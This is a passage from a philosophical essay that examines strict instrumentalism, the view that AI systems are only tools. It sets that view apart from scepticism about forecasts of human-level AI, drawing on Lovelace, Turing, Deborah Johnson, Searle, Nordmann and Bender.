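# Strict instrumentalism about AI: the view that machines are only tools and that forecasts of human-level AI are wishful thinking

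## What strict instrumentalism and forecasts of human-level AI each claim

Strict instrumentalism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that every machine, however capable, is a tool that people make and use for their own ends. People who hold this view often also think that forecasts of human-level AI (roughly, a machine that does most or all intellectual tasks as well as a person) are speculation or wishful thinking. The idea that technology is a tool is old and fairly ordinary when applied to hammers and turbines, but it becomes contentious when extended to language models, robots and their successors.

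*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, with AI systems building better AI systems until present judgements about what AI can't do no longer matter. It replies to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both utopian and dystopian writers do.

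This argument long predates language models. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied to Good and more recent writers who share his view that true AI is "utterly implausible". He recommended worrying instead about the faults of existing systems, such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because it had picked up abusive language from Twitter users.

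But none of these sceptics commits to the strict view. "Implausible" is weaker than "impossible", and Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that the picture of AI as a humanlike intelligence is inaccurate now and unlikely to become accurate. Critics apply the label "instrumentalist" more often than people adopt it themselves, so the position needs stating carefully.

### The instrumental definition

The best-known statement of the definition comes from Heidegger, who thought it inadequate. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he starts from two things everyone says about technology, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He connects the two because setting ends and finding the means to them is a human activity. He calls the result the "instrumental and anthropological definition of technology" and asks who would deny that it is correct. It applies to industrial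 technology as well as to handicraft. A radar station is more complex than a weather vane, but people build both to serve human purposes.

A later instrumentalist needs that step. If the radar station's complexity did not exclude it from the definition, it is not obvious why a language model's complexity should.

Heidegger himself gives strict instrumentalists little support, however. He holds that a correct statement picks out something pertinent about a thing but may still miss its essence, and he concludes that technology is "no mere means". He calls it a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things show up for people in the first place. Once engineers have dammed the Rhine for a power station, for example, the river shows up as a supplier of water power. This argument is not about whether machines could acquire minds, so someone could accept it and still think that no machine will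 ever have ends of its own.

The definition usually comes with the idea that tools are neutral. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, Feenberg calls instrumental theory the most widely accepted view of technology and identifies at least four claims in the word "neutral". A tool is neutral between the ends people use it for. It is also politically neutral, so a steam turbine is as useful under socialism as under capitalism. It is neutral in this way because it rests on true causal claims, which hold in every society. Finally, people can measure it by the same standard, efficiency, wherever they use it.

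Feenberg rejects instrumentalism, arguing that modern technology embodies the values of a particular industrial civilization, especially those of its elites. In one of his examples, an instrumentalist praises fast food as a nourishing meal without social complications, overlooking the family dinner it replaces. A more recent paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), separates a broad neutrality thesis (technology carries no stereotypes, ideologies or norms) from a narrow one (AI systems are independent of moral values such as fairness or honesty), and argues that AI can embody moral values.

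These are serious objections to neutrality, but strict instrumentalism doesn't require tools to be neutral. A hiring program that reflects its makers' prejudices is not neutral, but it is still something people made and use, and nobody would consider it more than a tool because it is biased.

### What "strict" adds

The definition so far generalizes about familiar technology. Strict instrumentalism extends it to every machine, present or future, at every level of ability. The philosopher David Gunkel, who has written about the view mainly to question it, sums it up as "not now, not ever".

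On the strict instrumentalist view, machines will never be more than tools, because no ability is of the right kind to turn a tool into anything else. This is a stronger claim than that today's chatbots are tools, which someone could believe while remaining open to changing their mind about a sufficiently strange new machine.

The claim also implies that machines are nothing more than tools. People use a draught horse for their own ends, but it can also suffer, so the fact that people built a machine and use it does not show that it is only a tool. A strict instrumentalist must also deny that the machine could be a moral agent, meaning a being that people can hold responsible for what it does, or a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* divides its material into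 issues about AI systems as objects, which people make and use, and issues about AI systems as subjects. Strict instrumentalists hold that no AI system is or ever will be a subject.

Gunkel does not accept strict instrumentalism. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) object to the usual practice of granting moral standing based on properties such as rationality, sentience or species, and propose a relational approach instead. Elsewhere, Gunkel concedes that instrumentalists may be right about what machines are, but finds their view out of touch with how people respond to them.

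People who hold strict instrumentalism are harder to find than its critics. The philosopher Deborah Johnson comes close, arguing that computer systems lack the intentions that moral agency requires. Joanna Bryson proposes that people should keep robots as tools, but this is advice about what to build, and it would have little point if machines could only be tools. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their slogan, "AI is normal technology", combines a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description and prediction do not cover all future machines, and the prescription is not a claim about what machines can be.

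*Artificial Persons* (2026) denies the strict claim that AI can never be more than a tool. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems could be persons, and that their personhood would depend more on the capacity to reason and act morally and to pursue a vision of the good than on any capacity to feel. Specialist opinion doesn't favour the strict claim either, at least on consciousness. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 22% of the philosophers of mind who answered rejected or leaned against consciousness in future AI systems, while about 50% accepted or leaned towards it. These figures don't settle the question, and a philosopher might doubt machine consciousness while agreeing with *Artificial Persons* about moral reasoning. But they do suggest that defenders of the strict view need to argue for it rather than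 treat it as common sense.

Strict instrumentalism about AI is unrelated to instrumentalism about scientific theories, the view that theories are devices for predicting observations and need not be true descriptions of the world. It is also unrelated to instrumental rationality, which is skill in choosing means to whatever ends one has. A machine might show a good deal of this skill whether or not it is a tool.

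### Human-level performance and human-level minds

"Human-level AI" is at least as vague a term as "tool". Many forecasters define it by performance. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses "AI" for a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three opponents from the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, uses a more demanding definition. It describes "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, generalize, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for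 strong AGI.

In principle, an observer could check a forecast of human-level AI without an opinion about the machine's inner life, though people could still disagree about what would fulfill the forecast. In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI, however it is defined, as a property of a system and its environment together, and they doubt that a laboratory could produce it just by scaling up language models.

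Other writers define human-level AI as a machine with a mind, which would have to understand what it says, form intentions and perhaps be conscious. Floridi illustrates "true AI" with a list of film characters, including HAL 9000 and Samantha from *Her*, and contrasts them with Siri and his Roomba. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* reports the philosopher Alva Noë's conclusion that computers "don't have concerns of their own", whereas people make meaning.

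A machine can be human-level by one of the two definitions and not by the other. A system might outdo every chemist at chemistry yet care about nothing, which would make it human-level in chemistry by performance but nowhere near human-level by mind. If the forecaster is talking about performance and the instrumentalist about minds, both can be right while each believes the other is mistaken.

### Four kinds of prediction

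Forecasts also differ in form. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they sort predictions into four kinds:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for particular milestones. Alan Turing, for example, expected machines to do tolerably well by the year 2000 at the test named after him, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.
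- Scenarios state what would follow if certain conditions held. If human-level AI proves cheap to operate and simple to duplicate, for example, ordinary people will lose their jobs in huge numbers.
- Plans state that a given course of action would succeed if someone took it. One could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles, or the field as a whole, and include claims that AI is impossible. One example is the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

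The AI Futures Project's figure of 2 to 10 years is a timeline, or dated forecast. Scenarios and plans are conditional forecasts, which a person can assert without expecting the condition to be met. Someone who calls a timeline speculative is saying that the evidence does not support its date, but someone who calls a scenario speculative may mean only that it is conditional, which its author already knows.

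This scheme counts claims of impossibility as predictions, so an instrumentalist who says that no machine will ever match people at intellectual work is also making a forecast and needs evidence for it.

If a machine counts as a tool whatever it can do, the claim that machines are only tools rules out no level of performance. No test result could contradict it, and it cannot contradict any forecast of performance. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because a machine, as a formal system, could not recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a sentence that, in effect, states its own unprovability within that system). They observe that this sweeping conclusion puts no limits on how well an intelligent machine could perform. The most they can extract from it is a modest testable claim, that self-reference will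 be a problem for advanced AIs.

### Two claims that come apart

People who dismiss human-level AI therefore claim both that the forecasts lack evidence and that machines are tools, whatever they can do.

Writers often fail to separate the claim that machines are only tools from the claim that forecasts of human-level AI are wishful thinking. Daily Philosophy calls the myth of thinking machines "an irrational fear or a wishful idealization" and then immediately describes language models as powerful tools developed through human expertise. The two claims are compatible, but someone can hold either without the other.

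Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the forecasts but don't hold the strict view of machines. In Asterisk they grant that strong AGI, if developed and deployed within the next decade, would not be normal technology, and that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Unlike the strict claim, their picture of AI as a controllable tool depends on how the technology turns out. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) traces speculation about AGI and superintelligence partly to opportunism and to the entrepreneur's rule of faking it until one makes it. If he is right, readers should trust the speculation less, but this too leaves open whether a machine could have interests.

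A person can also consistently expect human-level AI soon and regard it as only a tool. An engineer might expect that within ten years a single system will outperform every lawyer, chemist and programmer, and still see that system as a very large calculator whose owners answer for everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this view. They think that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, and that people would still have the work of controlling the systems and deciding how to use them.

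Different evidence bears on each claim. A history of failed forecasts is a reason to distrust the next one, but it does not show whether a machine could have goals of its own. Even a perfect argument that machines cannot have intentions would not change the engineer's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

People who infer one claim from the other usually argue that because AI is only a tool, talk of human-level AI is fantasy. That follows if "human-level" means having a mind and a mere tool must lack one, but not if it means doing the work as well as people do, because tools can do that. Pocket calculators surpassed most people at arithmetic decades ago. The reverse inference also fails, because every forecast date so far could be wrong and a machine might still turn out, much later than anyone predicted, to be more than a tool.

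## The argument that machines can only ever be tools

Arguments for the strict view usually start from the fact that people design machines and set them going, so it seems that whatever a machine does must go back to something a person decided. Ada Lovelace made this point in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), in a passage people still quote. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

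### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Punched cards would have controlled the engine, as they controlled the patterns woven on the Jacquard loom. Lovelace worked through one example in detail, the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. She showed that twenty-five operation cards would be enough to compute as many of them as anyone wanted. But someone first had to find the formula and work out the order of the steps, without any help from the engine.

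Lovelace suggested that the Analytical Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could process. She also thought people could give it arbitrary rules and get results they would not otherwise have thought of, although she expected this to be little more than an amusement. Since she allowed that the results could be new, her point seems to be about where the rules come from. She warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers, and also against undervaluing it once the exaggerations had collapsed. She thought that only building the engine would settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow mathematical analysis to its full extent.

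Turing (1950) replied to what he called "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in the paper that introduced his test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew, and that this did not rule out building a machine that thinks for itself. He added that the Analytical Engine might have had this ability. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed a programmer could have made it imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have too.

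Turing then considered stronger versions of the objection. One was that machines never do anything really new. He replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed that a teacher planted. Another was that machines never surprise anyone. Turing said they surprised him constantly, often because he had calculated carelessly, but he also thought the objection wrongly assumed that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

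Surprise is weak evidence that a machine has originated anything, though, because dice also surprise people and don't have ideas. Turing expected his critics to say that any surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine, and he accepted that this would lead back to the argument about consciousness.

I find his reply about learning machines more damaging to Lovelace's objection.

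He proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then teaching it, partly with reward and punishment signals. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. He pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine will often know little about what is going on inside it. When that is so, it is odd to insist that the machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

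An instrumentalist can answer that somebody still wrote the rules by which the machine learns. Turing accepted that those rules stay fixed, and said that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes laws that the framers never imagined, under procedures that the framers wrote, and whether this makes the framers the origin of those laws depends on what "origin" means. Lovelace's objection holds if it means only that people set up the learning, but not if it means that they must know or choose what the machine learns.

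### Johnson's five conditions

Showing that a machine's causal history leads back to people is therefore not enough to establish the strict view. Its defenders also have to explain why nothing with that history could act for itself. Deborah Johnson offered an explanation in 2006 in *Computer systems*, where she concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

Johnson begins by distinguishing between things people make and things that occur in nature. Computers are in the first group, along with toasters and cars, and they exist only because of human knowledge and institutions. She writes that future computer systems, however independently they behave, will also be direct or indirect products of human behaviour, social institutions and decisions.

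She then takes from the philosophy of action five conditions that behaviour must meet before it counts as an action and becomes open to moral judgement:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
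5. The effect falls on a moral patient, which the behaviour can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers meet all of these except the first. A computer's internal states cause it to change the pixels on a screen or send a signal to another device. The signal might switch off somebody's life support, which would affect a moral patient.

Johnson argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if their states were described as mental, they would have no intendings to act. She illustrates intending to act with two men, John and Jack. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. Since their beliefs and desires are identical, Johnson attributes the difference to John's intending to act, which she says came from his freedom. She argues that moral responsibility makes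 no sense without that freedom, which is why nobody blames a person for sneezing.

She considers the reply that some computers, such as neural networks, may not be deterministic either. She answers that people have "no way of knowing" whether a computer's indeterminacy is, or ever will be, like human freedom in the way that matters morally.

### Moral entities that are not neutral

Johnson calls computers "moral entities" rather than neutral tools. She criticizes people who deny that computers are moral agents and then treat them as if they had nothing to do with morality. Designers set up a computer system to respond to particular inputs in particular ways, and this directedness makes a moral difference even when the designers are no longer involved.

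Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child who steps on it many years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, and nobody was operating the mine when it exploded. But a designer made it respond to pressure from any source, and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson therefore thinks that designer, device and user acted together, and that it is a mistake to regard the explosion as something the mine did by itself.

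She gives the same analysis of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program learns from each attempt, so eventually neither its designer nor its user can know precisely how it works. Johnson says this changes nothing, because the program learns as somebody programmed it to learn. If its makers cannot foresee what it will do, they have taken a risk and should have been careful about releasing it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks designers can escape blame by pleading ignorance, but a less complete reply to Turing, who was asking what a machine could originate.

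In later work Johnson allowed computers a limited kind of agency. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare them to stockbrokers and lawyers, who pursue a client's interests instead of their own. They suggest that people should develop standards of diligence for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, still describes Johnson's view as instrumentalist, and it is probably as close to the strict view as any developed argument comes. But its conclusion covers only moral agency, so it leaves open whether a machine could be a moral patient.

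### Children, companies and other human products

Many things that exist because of human decisions are not tools. Parents decide to have children, raise them, send them to school and teach them most of what they know. Turing made a similar comparison in answering a theological objection to thinking machines. He thought people who built one would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do by having children.

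Companies are a closer comparison, because founders set them up for a purpose. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of when an organized group can be responsible for what it does, and Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies it to AI. On this account, an agent is responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and has the control it needs to choose between them. These conditions don't depend on who made the agent or why.

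Johnson could reply that parents do not design a child to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. She could also say that a company acts only through its staff, who are free in the ordinary sense, so its agency derives from theirs. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend entirely on freedom and intention. The child becomes a moral agent because she comes to form her own intentions, and her human origins do not prevent this.

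Johnson's own examples make it hard to argue that design, as opposed to human origin in general, prevents machines from being agents. She treats genetically modified foods as products of human contrivance, even though the contrivance is molecular. If bioengineers modified a human embryo as thoroughly as they now modify a crop, the adult who grew from it would be a human product in Johnson's sense, but hardly anyone would say that she could not keep or break a promise. If Johnson answered that the engineers had left the woman's freedom intact, her argument would again depend on freedom. Future machines may well be human products, but that doesn't show that they can't be agents.

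The premise is stronger as a claim about designers. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They describe an artificial agent as a program that follows a table of rules. They argue that, from the designer's point of view, a program that cannot modify its table is clearly not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for it. The case is harder if the program can modify the table. Even then, the designer's responsibility would not show that the program had none, since an employer and an employee can both be responsible for what the employee does.

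### Agency without mental states

Another way to resist Johnson is to reject her first condition. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition of agency that does not mention minds. On their definition, an agent is interactive (it responds to its surroundings by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", which is roughly the set of features an observer is considering. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it is not responsible for anything.

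This is the same Floridi who considers true AI "utterly implausible". His two positions are consistent, because his artificial moral agents don't need minds.

Johnson objects that some levels of abstraction are wrong for this question, especially those that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. Tollon describes a later example from Johnson and Keith Miller, who compare a traffic light with a police officer directing traffic. The two perform the same function but are not morally the same, and Johnson and Miller think treating them alike would reduce morality to function.

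Johnson seems to have the stronger argument about responsibility. Nobody can sensibly reproach a traffic light, and Floridi and Sanders don't claim otherwise. They use "moral agent" in a weaker sense than the one she denies to machines, so their definition doesn't refute her. She hasn't refuted them either. She says she is using the traditional account of moral agency without trying to defend it, so her paper gives a reader who doubts that account little reason to accept it.

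Definitions based on function don't automatically favour machines. Dai thinks a language model could meet List and Pettit's basic conditions for being an agent: it represents its surroundings, has some specification of how things should be, and acts to close the gap. The model's weights and activations would be the representation, the user's prompt and the model's fine-tuning would supply the specification, and the model would act by producing text. A robot arm that moves a bowl to the sink could qualify in a similar way. But Dai denies that such systems are responsible, largely because they lack the relevant control. A system might represent one action as morally better than another and still be unable to bring it about. This seems to be a matter of degree, since a system with more control over outcomes would come closer to meeting the condition.

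Dai also describes a rival view that an agent must make decisions from its own desires, and that AI is therefore not an agent. This view is close to Johnson's and raises the same question of whether a machine could ever develop such desires.

### The trouble with freedom

Johnson's freedom condition may exclude people as well as computers. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, they fixed that John would intend to shoot and that Jack would not, and neither man was free in Johnson's sense. Tollon argues that she assumes libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Many philosophers reject this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires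 free will and whether only humans can be responsible.

Johnson admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks accountability would be incoherent without it. She could correctly add that determinism would not turn computers into moral agents, because if nobody is free then nobody is a moral agent. That would preserve her conclusion about computers, but it would remove the contrast between people and machines that a strict instrumentalist needs.

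Johnson could instead adopt a more modest account of freedom. Tollon lists several, such as acting in accordance with one's aims, governing oneself, or acting without coercion or manipulation. People can be free in these ways even if determinism is true. Whether a machine could be free would then depend on whether it could have aims and govern itself by them, and calling it a human product doesn't settle that. Johnson's best reply might be that a designer who installs a machine's aims has manipulated it from the start. But parents and teachers instill many aims too, so she would need to explain why programming rules out freedom if education doesn't.

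Johnson's conclusion also goes further than her evidence. If people have no way of knowing whether a computer's indeterminacy will ever resemble human freedom, they should suspend judgement rather than conclude that computers can never be moral agents. Brey (2014) more cautiously allows that future robots may be capable of moral deliberation, but expects that they "will likely lack" other important features of human agents. His claim is easier to defend than Johnson's, and he presents it as a prediction.

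Johnson also has a practical reason for her position. She worries that if people treat computers as independent agents, they will stop paying attention to those who design and deploy them, and will come to think that technology develops on its own and that nobody can control it. The worry is sensible and supports close scrutiny of designers, but it does not show what machines can be, because a belief can have bad effects and still be true.

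### From "tool" to "no human-level AI"

Suppose, though, that Johnson is right and no machine will ever be a moral agent. This would put no limit on what machines can do, and she doesn't suggest that it would. She remarks that everyone in the debate agrees that computers are primitive compared with what they are likely to become. To get from her view to a dismissal of the forecasts, a sceptic needs a longer argument:

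1. Machines are tools.
2. Tools have no intentions of their own.
3. Human-level intelligence requires intentions of one's own.
4. So no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence.

If "human-level" means having a mind like a person's, the third premise is plausible, since a being that never intended anything would lack a large part of human mental life. But the conclusion then doesn't count against forecasts of how well machines will perform.

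If human-level intelligence means performing as well as people do, the third premise is false for many tasks, and Lovelace had an example. She looked at about 295 coefficients that astronomers had calculated for the moon's motion. Different calculations gave opposite signs for 14 of them, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She expected the Analytical Engine to eliminate errors of computation. Even if it could originate nothing, it would thus have done better than the astronomers at part of their work.

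Johnson and Miller grant something similar. As Tollon explains, they distinguish scientific models, which have to match the world, from "operational" models, which only have to produce a result. An automated trading program is an operational model, so it doesn't need to reproduce a trader's thinking as long as it makes money. Such programs are often useful because they do better than human decision-makers.

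A sceptic might object that these tasks are narrow, whereas the forecasts concern nearly all intellectual work. Perhaps a machine without intentions can trade shares but cannot run a research programme, because a researcher must choose problems and decide when to abandon them. Morgan (2018) gives this objection some support in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*. He discusses a survey in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected around 70 definitions of intelligence and distilled them into an ability to achieve objectives in varied environments. Morgan complains that they left out features psychologists had included, such as planning, good sense and initiative.

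This is the most promising way to defend the third premise, but it turns the premise into a testable prediction that machines without intentions will perform badly at work that calls for initiative. Johnson's worm program already selects its targets, improves its methods and reports back, and by her account it intends nothing. That is a long way from a research programme, but nobody can determine what engineers can build just by classifying the result as a tool.

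### Searle's room and Dijkstra's submarine

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, from "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind. He attacked only strong AI. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

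Searle's thought experiment assumes a program that performs perfectly. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a machine could converse as well as people do without understanding a word, so it gives no reason to expect machines to perform worse than people. Sceptics who use it to dispute forecasts of machine performance misread what Searle was arguing against.

He was not a strict instrumentalist, either. In a passage reproduced by the MIT Open Learning Library, he writes that "only a machine could think", and he counts brains as machines of the right kind. He denies that a program alone could be enough for thought. In his view, an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and presumably it could also have intentions.

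The terms "weak" and "strong" have since changed meaning, which makes it easier to confuse the two kinds of claim. Morgan explains that "weak AI" now usually refers to AI considered as a set of functions, and "strong AI" to AI considered as an entity with characteristics such as purpose or consciousness. In *AI 2027*, however, the "strong" in "strong AGI" refers to performance. Someone who responds to that term with the Chinese room argument is therefore answering a claim that *AI 2027* doesn't make.

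The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't normally say that submarines swim, perhaps because swimming involves moving a body in a certain way, but this choice of words has no effect on how fast a submarine crosses the Atlantic. Dijkstra's comparison works well for questions about performance, but it doesn't show that questions about minds are always irrelevant. If a machine had intentions, for example, that would matter a great deal to whether anyone could blame it.

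### What kind of claim "not ever" is

The strict view still depends on the words "not ever", which a strict instrumentalist can mean in more than one way. They might mean, as an empirical claim, that no machine anyone builds will in fact have intentions of its own. That would be a forecast, and it would extend much further than the forecasts instrumentalists usually complain about. The AI Futures Project looks 2 to 10 years ahead, whereas "not ever" covers every machine that people will ever build. Someone who dismisses the shorter forecast because nobody can see that far ahead has even more reason to doubt the longer one.

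Past machines give limited support to the argument that machines can only ever be tools. Turing thought that most claims about what machines could never do rested on a crude induction. People had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, since both groups generalize from a large sample taken from too small a part of the world. He also suspected that some people denied that machines could think because they dreaded the consequences.

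A strict instrumentalist might reply that some claims about the whole future are reasonable, such as physicists' claim that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine. But that claim rests on the laws of thermodynamics, which experiments have confirmed independently, and there is no comparable law about machines and intentions. Searle comes closest to offering one, but he makes an exception for any machine with the causal powers of a brain.

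The other possibility is that "not ever" is true by definition, because "machine" just means something that people make and use for their own ends. Nothing could then refute the strict view, but only because it would not rule out any forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. Even if an instrumentalist decided that a system able to design new medicines and argue with its owners about strategy no longer counted as a machine, someone could still build it.

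## When a forecast is hypothetical and when it is unsupported

Someone who regards machines as tools therefore needs a separate reason to dismiss forecasts of human-level AI. The usual reason is that the forecasts are hypothetical, but critics use this word for several complaints. They may mean that a forecast is conditional, that nobody has defined its terms, that it describes something merely possible, or that it extrapolates wrongly from what machines already do. A forecast can be open to only one of these complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

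### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) complained about a habit in debates on nanotechnology. A speaker begins by supposing that some technology might appear and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. The speaker treats the technology as only possible in the first half of the sentence but as inevitable by the second. One of Nordmann's examples is the argument that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, people need to change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible. But only someone who already expects machine intelligence to lead to such agency has a reason to start redrafting the criminal code.

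This example later came up in the European Parliament. De Pagter recounts in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* that in 2017 the Parliament suggested the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they caused. An open letter from 156 AI experts rejected the idea.

Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. He accepts as a "perfectly legitimate conditional" that if people could become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality in the relevant period is already complicit in murder, so a factual doubt about the research is treated as a moral wrong.

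He objects to people presenting hypothetical cases as foresight, not to hypothetical cases in general. Philosophers have always used improbable cases, and he thinks they learn from them without believing them. He contrasts people who present such cases as foresight with those who worry about global warming, who first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He points out that nobody was calling for ethical consideration of life under water. He also considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not devote to incredible futures while existing technologies need attention.

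The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation is a red herring. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thinks people should focus on the issues where they can do the most good, which may not be the most current or likely ones. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation about computing on similar grounds, adding that it lets people raise questions they might otherwise never voice.

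Roache seems to have the better view of how to allocate attention, but her view depends on keeping the "if" that Nordmann wants to protect. Deciding where effort would do the most good requires weighing the stakes of a scenario by its probability. Dropping the "if" in effect sets that probability at 100%, while dismissing the scenario because it contains an "if" sets it at zero.

Cynthia Selin, whom De Pagter cites, also objected that Nordmann never sorted acceptable speculation from unacceptable. Nordmann does offer a rough test. One sign of a reasonable extrapolation, he suggests, is that it underpins research somebody is currently funding. Human-level AI passes this test because companies now raise money to build it. The forecasts are therefore worth scrutinizing today, although funding a project does not show that it will succeed.

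The complaint applies only to conditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast gives dates, so a critic has to show that the evidence is too weak to support them.

### Terms that nobody has defined

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, match photographs of faces, translate, and generate text. Bender says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that grouping them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She also asks whether the term means doing something that previously only people could do, or doing anything people can do. In the second case, somebody still has to say what counts as a thing people can do.

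This is a serious problem for the bare forecast that "AI will reach human level by 2035." In 2035, one person will point to a machine that proves theorems, another will point to the same machine's failure to run a shop, and they will have no way to tell from the forecast which of them is right.

But Bender warns that discussions without a working definition risk incoherence, and a forecaster can supply one. Turing did so when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test that anyone can score by counting an interrogator's wrong guesses. A forecaster today might choose 500 tasks from the work of lawyers, chemists and programmers, have independent experts grade the results without knowing who produced them, cap the machine's costs at the human wage, and set a closing date. People who disagreed about the nature of intelligence could still agree on whether the forecast had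 come true.

Observers could check only part of the definition of "strong AGI" in Asterisk. They could test whether a system does a given job faster and more cheaply than people, but they could argue for a long time about whether it does "virtually everything" people can do.

A definition that people can score may still measure the wrong thing. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn the user's statements into questions. He thought that anyone who saw the rules would realize that the program understood nothing. But Bender relates that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A machine with very little ability can therefore do well on a test that depends on the impression it makes in conversation. This criticism applies to particular tests, so a forecaster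 can respond by choosing a better one.

Bender's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with her main argument. She says that none of the technologies sold as AI lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" made for it. But if a claim is too vague to confirm, nobody can refute it either. A reader who finds a forecast undefined should ask the forecaster what would count as success before predicting failure.

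### What is merely possible

Floridi's complaint in *Should we be afraid of AI?* is about plausibility. He compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building, where a visitor can panic about the monsters that might be inside or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. Floridi accepts that true AI is logically possible, but very little follows from that, since monsters are logically possible too.

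Nordmann draws a related distinction between physical possibility, meaning whatever the laws of nature allow, and technical possibility, meaning only what people can build. He thinks enthusiasts for nanotechnology often treat what is physically possible as if it were technically possible. For example, a computer the size of a planet may be physically possible, but that would be a strange reason to expect one.

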